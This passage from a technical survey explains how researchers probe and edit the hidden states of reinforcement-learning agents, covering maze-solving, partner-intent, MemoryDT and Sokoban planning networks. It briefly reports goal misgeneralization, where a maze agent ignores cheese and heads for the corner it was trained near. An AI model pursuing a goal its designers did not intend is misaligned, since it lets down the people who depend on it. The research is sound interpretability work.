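A reduction can also fail because the memory is continuous. Suppose someone rounds the invented unit's L to the nearest 0.5 after every update, which gives a machine with 11 states between 0 and 5. Without rewards, a preference of 2 should fade to zero. With rounding, it goes from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1. The next update gives 0.8, which rounds back to 1, so the preference stays there. The machine would keep choosing the first action 73% of the time, whereas the real agent would become indifferent. With repeated rewards starting from indifference,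 the machine's L would stop at 4 instead of 5. Rounding has created attractors that the network doesn't have, and short episodes might not reveal them.

An investigator can check for these problems by running the machine and the network on the same new observations and comparing their action probabilities at every step, including in rare situations and in runs much longer than those used to build the machine. It also helps to count how often a new episode requires a transition missing from the table. If this keeps happening as more episodes are recorded, the list of states is incomplete.

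These checks matter most when someone wants a guarantee. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) used the same kind of coding to extract finite-state machines that a program can check against formal requirements, such as never entering a forbidden area. A proof about the machine applies to the original network only if the two always choose the same actions. One way around this is to use the network only to build the machine and let the machine control the system, although the proof still depends on an accurate model of the environment.

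## Changing the hidden state to test what it does

Probes and maps describe a network without changing it, so an investigator has to edit the hidden state to test whether the agent uses the information they reveal.

### Kinds of edit

In the table, h is the hidden state in the current run, h′ is the hidden state in another run, and S is a chosen set of units. A direction v lists how much to change each unit, and α scales these amounts.

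| Edit | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a value | hᵢ ← c | Does the agent act as if c were the true value? |
| Zero ablation | h_S ← 0 | Does the behavior need the output of these units? |
| Mean ablation | h_S ← average of h_S over many runs | Does the behavior need these units to vary? |
| Resampling | h_S ← h′_S | Do these units carry the difference between the two runs? |
| Adding a direction | h ← h + αv | Does pushing the state this way change behavior as predicted? |
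| Transplanting the memory | h ← h′ | Does the memory as a whole carry the difference between the two runs? |

Zero and mean ablation can suggest different roles for the same unit. Suppose a unit's value u is 7 after a left cue and 5 after a right cue, and the score for turning left minus the score for turning right is d = 6(u − 6). The agent then makes the correct turn 99.8% of the time. Setting u to 0 gives d = −36, so the agent always turns right, and the unit seems to favor left turns regardless of the cue. Setting u to its average of 6 gives d = 0 and a 50% chance of each turn, which correctly shows that the agent needs the unit to tell the cues apart.

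Resampling uses only values that the network has produced, but the result depends on the donor run. A donor with the opposite cue and the same position in the corridor tests for the cue. If the position also differs, the edit mixes the effects of cue and position.

Setting a value is easiest when designers have given the memory a known meaning. The robot policy in *SAGE* (2025) receives camera images and an inferred state, and is supposed to grasp a red block when the state is 0 and a blue block when it is 1. In three trials, the experimenters replaced this state with a random sequence of 15 zeros and ones while the images stayed the same. They concluded that the state decides which block the robot grasps.

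In an ordinary hidden state, nobody knows which units to set, so transplanting the whole memory is a good first test. There is little reason to search for the responsible units unless the transplant has an effect. Li and colleagues found that a transplant cut the time their maze agents needed to settle on a route from about 250 steps to 50, and then narrowed down which part of the memory was responsible. They first found the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with features of the route. The agent still typically needed only 50 steps when they kept the values along these directions and replaced everything else with noise, but it needed 250 again when they replaced only these values.

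### Matched runs

The effect of an edit is the difference between what the agent did and what it would have done without the edit. In a simulation, an investigator can observe both. Two runs share the same weights, seeds and history up to some step, where the investigator edits one of them and leaves the other alone. If Y is any measure of later behavior, the effect is

Y(edited run) − Y(unedited run).

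Matching also prevents randomness in the choice of action from hiding or imitating an effect. A program can choose a turn by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and going left if the number is below the probability of a left turn. In the earlier example with three carriers of the cue, flipping one carrier lowered this probability from 99.8% to 88.1%. If both runs use the same random number, the turn changes only when that number is between 0.881 and 0.998, and only the edit can have caused the change.

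Once the actions differ, chance can also make the two runs diverge. If a single generator supplies all the random numbers, an event that happens in only one run, such as a predator appearing, can shift every number drawn afterwards. Separate generators for the agent and the environment reduce this problem. An empty edit, which replaces the hidden state with an exact copy of itself, is also a useful check, because if the run then differs from the original, the replay is faulty.

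Animal experiments can only approximate this design, because nobody can replay a moment in a brain. A neuroscientist can instead silence a brain region on randomly chosen trials and compare the average results with and without silencing, but detecting small effects this way takes many trials.

Physical robots have the same problem, even when a researcher has full access to the network that controls them. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, could reproduce their policy's saved actions exactly on a computer, but when they repeated trials on the physical robot from the same history, the arm did not reliably move even in the same general direction. A different random seed changed the joint angles by 0.0674 radians, compared with 0.0076 for a different memory. When the variation between trials is nine times as large as an effect, a researcher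 needs about 320 trials to bring the standard error of the average down to half the effect.

### The next action and the whole episode

Zhang and colleagues also ran matched tests in simulation. In one task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. They created pairs of histories that ended with identical images and robot positions, so only the memory could indicate the right tray. Swapping the memories changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. But the robot favored the correct tray only 72.9% of the time, and it did so with both memories and all three random seeds in only 20 pairs.

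In a second task, moving two blocks among three trays, swapping the memories changed the action in all 24 pairs, but it only altered the arm's path slightly and never changed which tray the robot chose. Someone who measured only whether the action changed would have concluded that the robot used its memory in every case.

An edit can also change the agent's decision without an obvious effect on its next action. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's stored history early in a run with one that pointed to the other tray. The robot's next few movements did not favor either tray, but it later went to the tray indicated by the new memory in all 24 continuations. Investigators should therefore record the action probabilities right after the edit, where the agent ends up, and how much reward it earns.

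### Dose, timing and controls

A strong edit can make a minor component look decisive. In the agent with three carriers, flipping one from +1 to −1 rarely changes the turn. Setting it to −4 gives d = 2 + 2 − 8 = −4, and the agent turns left only 2% of the time. At −4, one carrier outweighs the other two, but it never has that value in ordinary runs. An investigator should try edits of several strengths and compare the edited values with the range in the recordings.

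Adding a direction has the same weakness, because a long enough step in a straight line can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that moves the activations along the curved surface where they normally lie.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the memory the policy could read. The agent is a small transformer that reads its most recent steps, up to 32 of them, and a short summary of everything earlier. It averages these using weights proportional to e raised to a score. Subtracting β from the summary's scores therefore multiplies its weight, relative to everything else, by e^(−β), which is 37% for β = 1 and 5% for β = 3. The agent did worse as β increased, which is good evidence that it used the summary.

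Clearing the summary completely made the agent do much worse on a card-counting task than a similar agent trained without a summary. The agent trained without one had learned to use its recent steps well, which the other had never needed to do. The drop in performance from an ablation measures how much this particular network relies on a component, and it can exceed the component's value for the task.

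The timing of an edit matters because a recurrent network keeps changing its state afterward. In the one-unit memory that multiplies L by 0.8 at every step, an edit of 1 shrinks to 0.11 after ten steps. A network with separate attractors for "left" and "right" will return to its original attractor after a small edit, but an edit that crosses the boundary between them will reverse the memory for the rest of the walk. A single weak edit that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the agent doesn't use its memory. The investigator can repeat the edit at every step or make it just before the decision.

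Almost any large disturbance can spoil an agent's behavior, so the investigator should compare each edit with random edits of the same size, made at the same step of the same runs. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) includes such a comparison for a small gridworld agent and uses separate validation data to set the strength of its edits. Setting the strength on the test runs would make the edits look more effective than they are.

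The best evidence from a transplant is a change in behavior in a predicted direction. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studied larger agents that save notes in files. It split their runs and continued them with the original notes, blank notes or notes from another task. Blank notes reduced success by 14.1 percentage points and the wrong notes by 11.5. The agents needed their notes, but these averages don't show whether the agents followed the wrong notes. Wang and colleagues got more direct evidence from a task where an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key. When they gave the agent a summary from another room, it tended to go first to where the key had been in that room.

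### The maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used several of these edits on an agent that searches mazes for cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory across steps and chooses each action from the current image alone, so the researchers edited activations within a single calculation and repeated the edit at every step. The lack of memory also made matching easy, because the same image always gives the same action probabilities.

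Langosco and colleagues trained the network with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese. Straight-line distance had a small effect of its own, even though it doesn't affect how long the walk takes.

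About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely action at the point of separation changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

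The gap between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the channels influence the agent through the cheese's location. The 40% is harder to interpret alone, because the best turn is often the same for two different cheese locations. A useful benchmark would be how often the action changes when someone moves the real cheese between the same locations.

Mini and colleagues also measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and included randomly chosen channels as a control.

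| Channels resampled | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These numbers are small, probably because most squares are in corridors where only one direction makes sense. The cheese's location mattered for the tracking channels but not for the random ones. But about 70% of the change remained when the location was the same, so the tracking channels also carry other information that affects the agent. The researchers describe this result as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

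### Redirecting the agent

If a high activation marks the cheese's location, creating one elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues set one activation in one channel to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze. The agent often went there instead of to the real cheese. However, changing this one activation out of 32,768 could not steer the agent everywhere, and it was hardest to steer it to places far from the path to the top-right corner.

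To measure this, they removed the cheese and computed the probability that the agent would walk straight to each square. They took the geometric mean over the steps, so that distant squares would not score lower merely for being distant:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t),

where πₖ is the probability of the correct action at step k. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The difference looks small, but it adds up over a route. With these probabilities at every step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake is 1.3% in the first case and 2.6% in the second.

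Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. This is likely, but the edit was also crude, because it changed only one value in each of the 11 channels, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of values across them. Resampling all 11 channels from a run with the cheese at the target would help separate the two explanations. If the agent still responded less than it does to real cheese, the missing part would have to be in the other 117 channels.

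They also tried subtracting a "cheese vector", which is the activations at the agent's starting square with the cheese present minus the activations there without it. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. At the starting square this result is guaranteed, because subtracting the difference gives the activations for a maze without cheese, but the same vector also worked after the agent had moved further through the maze. It also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, so it seems to remove the signal for cheese in a particular place rather than reduce a general tendency to seek cheese. In some mazes, however, subtracting it did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese.

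Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, possibly because the network already responds fully to the cheese it detects, so doubling the signal has no further effect. A second vector, meant to represent the top-right corner, also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Testing only addition or only subtraction would have given an incomplete picture of what each vector does.

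### A partner's intention

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) reports the opposite outcome, with decoding working well and control hardly working at all. Two agents on a 9 × 7 grid move to goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent is given its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide at the entrance to a corridor. Their network is a convolutional LSTM, which keeps a separate set of memory values for each square.

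Cao used linear probes to decode from one agent's memory which corridor its partner would take. At the start the probes did no better than chance. At step 4 they were right 75.5% of the time, and by step 5 their F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, had risen from 0.344 to 0.903. Cao then added the probe's weights for a chosen corridor to the agent's memory, scaled to match the memory's magnitude. This shifted the action probabilities slightly at that step but did not change the agent's long-run behavior. Only the edit for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than adding a random vector, shifting the probabilities 1.35 times as much.

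That factor is very small. The memory contains 2,016 numbers, and a random vector in a space of that many dimensions has only about 2% of its length along any given direction. If the policy read the partner's intention along a single direction and the edit had matched it, the edit should have moved the relevant scores roughly 45 times as far as a random edit.

Cao's preferred explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the intention but differs from the one the policy uses. This can happen with just two units. Let c be +1 or −1 for the partner's two possible intentions, and let n be some other quantity, such as the agent's own position. The first unit holds c + n and the second holds n. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which gives c exactly, so its weights are (1, −1). Suppose the policy uses the sum of the units, c + 2n. This sum depends on c, but adding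 the probe's weights to the hidden state raises one unit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, so the sum stays the same. Adding the average difference between states with c = +1 and c = −1, which is (2, 0), would change the sum by 2.

Probe weights sometimes work for steering, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in an agent that plays Sokoban. But if an edit with probe weights fails, the agent may still use the information that the probe detects.

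The agent may also have had little need to know its partner's intention. It already knew its own goal, and the partner's choice mattered only when the two might collide. By step 5, the partner may have been so close to its corridor that its position revealed its choice. In that case, a probe on the current observation would predict the choice as well as a probe on the memory, and the next observation would contradict any injected false belief. In the maze network, by contrast, the researchers reapplied their edit at every step.

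I think the most informative next step would be to swap the agent's memories between two matched runs in which it has the same goal but its partner heads for different corridors. The investigator could do this shortly before the agent has to yield or go ahead. If the agent's behavior didn't change, it probably doesn't use a memory of its partner's intention at that point. If it changed course, the information would be in the memory and the probe's direction would be wrong. Cao also points out that both agents used the same weights. The agent could therefore be predicting its partner from its own habits, and training the two separately would help test this.

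### Editing a memory in a context window

Some agents have no recurrent hidden state and instead reread a record of recent events, called a context window, before every action. Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, trained one such agent, MemoryDT, a three-layer transformer with a window of nine time steps. MemoryDT learned by predicting the actions in 24,000 recorded episodes of a recurrent reinforcement learning agent. Its input also includes a target reward, so a user can request good or bad play.

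At the start of each episode, the agent stands beside a key or a ball. It then walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It must go to the object that matches the starting object. On the usual route, only the first frame in the window shows the starting object.

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, edited this frame and measured the agent's preference between left and right at the junction. MemoryDT represents each object at each position as a list of 256 numbers and adds these lists together to represent a frame. Bloom and Bailey found a direction that separated keys from balls at all the positions where the first object might appear, with keys on one side of zero and balls on the other. This suggested that they could fool the agent when the first object was a key by leaving it in place and adding two balls elsewhere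 in the frame. If each object contributes about equally, the sum along this direction goes from +1 to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

They compared the result with simply exchanging the key for a ball, using the measure

(preference with added objects − original preference) / (preference after the exchange − original preference).

This is 0 if the added objects do nothing and 1 if they work as well as the exchange. Most results were between 0.8 and 0.9, even though no frame in the training data contained such a combination. Adding a single object had a less consistent effect. In one case, the result was 0.43 with the object at one position and 0.03 with it at another.

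Bloom and Bailey then changed the frame's value along the key–ball direction without adding objects. As they varied the size of this change, the preference changed in much the same way as it had with the added objects, which is good evidence that the objects affected the preference through this direction.

An edit to a stored frame doesn't fade as it might in a recurrent state, because the agent rereads the frame until it drops out of the window. But timing still matters within each calculation. By resampling activations layer by layer, Bloom found that information about the first object moves almost immediately to the position where the network computes its next action, so editing the first frame's activations in a later layer would probably be too late to affect that action.

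Reversing the value did not reverse the preferred turn in one arrangement, with the key on the left, the ball on the right and a high requested reward. Bloom had noticed that in this arrangement, when the first object was a key, the agent could turn around at the junction, look at the object again and then go to the correct side. Its first turn may therefore be the start of a second look rather than a choice between the objects, and only a recording of the whole episode would distinguish the two. The second look also adds an unedited frame to the window, so an investigator who wanted the false memory to last would have to edit that frame as well.

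## Reverse-engineering an agent that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one push can make a level unsolvable. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers studied one type of Sokoban agent first through its behavior, then with probes and edits, and finally through its weights.

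In Sokoban, the current image shows every wall, box and target, so the agent doesn't need to remember past observations, unlike in the corridor. The hidden state is still useful because it can carry unfinished computation from one move to the next.

### The game and the network

The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are all wall. They come in unfiltered, medium and hard sets. In the version that most later work used, the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

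*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its convolutional LSTM layers keep separate memory values for each square of the board. They update these values with 3 × 3 kernels, so a square's new values depend on the old values at that square and its eight neighbors.

The DRC(3,3) version has three such layers with 32 channels each. For every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, or nine layers of computation in sequence. Two ordinary layers then convert the last layer's output into action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

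On a 10 × 10 board, the three layers output 3 × 32 × 100 = 9,600 values and carry forward the same number of cell values. The network has 1.29 million weights, about 0.8 million of them in the ordinary layers at the end. The convolutional part is easier to explain than its size suggests, because it applies the same kernels at every square.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent with model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search program. They wanted to know whether it would learn to plan anyway.

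### Extra thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra computing time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, while two networks designed to imitate planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

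Extra thinking time improved the agent's performance on medium levels by about 5%. The agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. An ordinary LSTM did not improve with the extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and published it. Six thinking steps raised its success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent could solve some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. Extra time therefore seems to help partly by preventing greedy moves.

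The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. The researchers argue that this gives its network time to improve the plan, even though each step reduces its reward. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

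The researchers also retrained the agent with an added action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent waited instead of walking in circles, but the total time it spent waiting and circling stayed roughly constant.

Another piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. On hard levels, probes showed the F1 score of the agent's plan rising by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 points at matching times outside them. But plans at the start of cycles scored 51.1% on average, against 68.1% for plans at the matching times, so they had more room to improve. In both cases, each step closed about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

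Behavioral experiments show that extra computation helps, but they don't show what the network computes. More time would also help a network that needed several rounds of computation just to recognize a difficult position.

### Decoding a plan from each square

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush and colleagues, sets three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

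They trained a separate DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on 8 × 8 boards, with an input that listed the contents of each square instead of showing an image. They then used linear probes to decode two things about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction
- whether it will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

Each probe labeled a square as up, down, left, right or never. Its only inputs were the 32 cell values that one layer stored for that square, so it had just 160 weights.

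These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation. Adding the values for the eight neighboring squares barely improved these probes, though it helped the observation probes a lot. The network therefore uses each position in its own grid to store what will happen at the corresponding square.

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Early in a level, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers also gave the agent five thinking steps, which added 15 rounds of computation. The decoded plans matched the agent's later behavior increasingly well over those rounds.

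Bush and colleagues also connected this growth to the agent's success. They built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it had length 14. This fits the idea that a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

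The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. In some levels, the decoded plan first sent a box through a corridor where the agent could not have got behind it to push it, then changed to a longer route that worked. In others, the plan sent two boxes to the same target before redirecting one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These examples show that the network revises its plans, but not what quantity, if any, it uses to compare them.

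### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction of travel at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

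| Edited layer | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes, whose directions were similar in size to the trained ones, gave widely varying results. The standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points for walking routes in the third layer. Some random directions must have redirected the agent in many levels and others in very few, so a single random control could have been badly misleading.

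Success fell when the researchers left out the "never" edits, especially for walking routes. Much of the edits' effect therefore came from making the agent avoid the short route rather than from attracting it to the long one.

Edits can also send the agent along a longer route just by damaging the network. Bush and colleagues addressed this with 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. With a suitable choice of layer and strength, adding a single planned step into the corridor, or a different first push, enabled the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, which damage would be unlikely to do.

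### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines all the channels of a layer, so it doesn't show which ones hold the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the network published in 2024, inspected all 96 output channels by hand, and found that they could read many of them directly. For example, when a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box to the right from there.

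| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which the agent will push a box in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned movement in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
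| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the box, agent and combined groups path channels. They take some care to read because some use negative values to mark a planned move, and many are shifted by a square or so relative to the board.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan two pushes from the same square. If one box must go right from a square now and another must go down from it later, a long-term channel holds the later push. The short-term "down" channel becomes active there only after the first box has left the square.

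To test whether these channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute their values from the current image and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

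The control rules out group size as the explanation, but not differences in how active the channels are, since erasing large values disturbs a network more than erasing small ones. The agent could still solve many levels without its stored plan, probably because it can rebuild part of the plan at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar plan in a network with no memory, which recomputes everything from the current image and solves 59.4% of medium levels.

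The researchers then edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | 82.5% |
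| Agent-movement probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% confirm the labels of the next-action channels but provide little evidence about planning. These channels pass the chosen move to the final layers, so editing them is close to editing the action itself. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

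Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that earlier probes found a representation that predicts behavior but doesn't cause it, because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. This is plausible for the agent-movement probe but too strong for the box-movement probe. Intervening with the box-movement probe changed the action in 82.5% of cases, only slightly less often than intervening on the channels that represent the plan.

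### Why the intervention scores are not comparable

Bush and colleagues' agent-movement edits succeeded in up to 98.8% of levels and the 2024 agent-movement probe succeeded in 20.7% of cases, but the two groups measured different things.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent completed a whole level by a chosen route. They used handmade levels with one important choice, edited several squares, and repeated the edits throughout the episode. Once the agent had started along the long route, its own planning could take it the rest of the way. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a single action changed, at many moments in ordinary levels. At many of those moments the agent was pushing a box, so a walking direction had little effect.

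A high score on one test therefore doesn't imply a high score on the other. Suppose an edit changes each action as intended 86.3% of the time, independently of the others. The agent would then complete a route that required one such change 86.3% of the time, but a route that required ten only 23% of the time.

Even the 82.5% depends on a generous definition of success. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried each of the three alternative directions for a push and counted the edit as a success if any of them worked. When they tested each direction separately, the box-movement probe succeeded 49.3% of the time and the agent-movement probe 7.1%. They introduced the generous definition because the agent often did not make a push that would have ruined the level. The 2025 scores use the generous definition.

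### Building a path on a small board

The plan can be read from the channels, and the kernels between them show how the network builds it. An invented example is a board with one box and one target, surrounded by walls.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | | | | |
| 2 | | box | | | |
| 3 | | | | | |
| 4 | | | | target | |
| 5 | | | | | |

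The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Below, (2,3) means row 2, column 3.

The network starts path segments at the box and the target. The layers that process the image are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) could multiply their weights with those of the next layer to get one 9 × 9 kernel from the image to each channel they examined. The kernels for box movement respond to boxes and targets. On the invented board, they would activate "down" and "right" at the box. They would also activate "right" at (4,3) and "down" at (3,4), the squares from which one push would put a box on the target.

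Plan extension kernels then make the segments longer. A forward kernel copies "right" from (2,2) to (2,3), because a box pushed right from (2,2) arrives at (2,3). A backward kernel copies "right" from (4,3) to (4,2), because a box at (4,3) could have come from (4,2). These kernels encode the part of the game's rules that determines where a push moves a box. Other kernels handle turns by activating "right" at (4,2) when a downward path arrives there. The turn kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them. After a few rounds, the forward and backward segments meet and both routes are complete.

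Extension would also carry "right" from (4,3) onto the target at (4,4), as if the box should continue past it. Channels that mark targets and the kernels that read the image add a negative value there, which cancels the step. Walls produce negative values in a similar way.

Negative values also remove routes that fail. Suppose a wall at (2,4) prevents the box from going right twice. The "right" channel becomes negative at the wall. The backward kernel copies this value just as it would a positive one, first to (2,3) and then to the box at (2,2). If each copy kept 80% of the value, −1 at the wall would contribute −0.8 at (2,3) and −0.64 at the box. This weakens "right" at the box, so "down" can become the stronger direction.

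Taufeeque and colleagues tested this form of backtracking on a larger level by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a path through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between routes.

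If both routes remain possible, the network has to select one. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reduce each other's activation, so a small lead grows. Suppose that in each round, a channel's new value is 1.2 times its old value minus 0.4 times the other channel's old value, and can't fall below zero. If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, they become 0.52 and 0.36 after one round, 0.48 and 0.22 after two, and 0.55 and 0 after four. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in the real network, two equally good routes both stayed active. Long-term channels don't suppress each other this way, so a push planned for later can stay active in them.

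To push the box down from (2,2), the agent must stand at (1,2), so the network copies the "box down" activation one square up into an "agent down" channel. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent at (1,1) to (1,2). The next-action channels then keep only the move at the agent's current square, here a step to the right, and spread it across the board for the final layers to read. After each move, the new image cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

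The weights are messier than this description. The extension patterns are clear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they show for "box down" don't match the ideal pattern, often because the pattern is shifted or covers an extra square or two. The averages describe the main tendency, and the deviations may be harmless or may do something nobody has identified.

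### Larger boards

The kernels work on boards of any size, but the final layers accept only 10 × 10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced those layers with a small probe. The probe chose the same action as the original layers 77.9% of the time on medium levels. With the probe, the agent solved some much larger levels, including one of 13 × 17. It also solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at every larger size, no matter how much computation time it was given.

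The later study traced this to activations that faded as a path grew longer, which kept the network from extending a path beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The researchers applied a constant multiplier to the kernels that update the hidden state, without retraining the network. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 × 20.

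The paper's main text says that a constant factor of 1.4 solved the 40 × 40 level, but its appendix gives the factor as 1.2. The appendix also shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while other activations changed chaotically, so the factor that worked was probably 1.2.

The range is narrow because the effect of scaling the weights compounds with each extension. If each extension keeps 80% of the activation, only 0.1% remains after 30 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activations would grow until they reached the units' limit, and wrong paths would persist as strongly as right ones.

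This is a good test of the explanation, because the explanation led the researchers to a change that improved the agent on levels it had never seen. The main text describes scaling the plan extension kernels, but the successful edit was broader and scaled all the kernels that carry the hidden state forward. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well. The result supports the idea that fading limits the plan, but not that the identified kernels are the only ones that matter.

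### Other seeds and the course of training

The detailed analysis covers a single trained network. To see whether others work the same way, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) trained four more with different seeds and labeled their channels automatically. A channel received a label if its activations separated squares where a move would happen from squares where it wouldn't with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

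In each new network, the method found between 28 and 36 channels for planned movement or the next action, compared with 38 in the original. All four networks had long-term and short-term channels, as well as forward and backward extension kernels. Most also had clear competition between directions.

This is good evidence that training tends to produce the same structure in this type of network. But on the original network, the automatic labels agreed only moderately with the hand-made ones, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels. The replication covers the channels and weights, while the main ablation and editing results come from the original network. Bush and colleagues' separately trained agent provides some independent support, because editing its plans changed its behavior.

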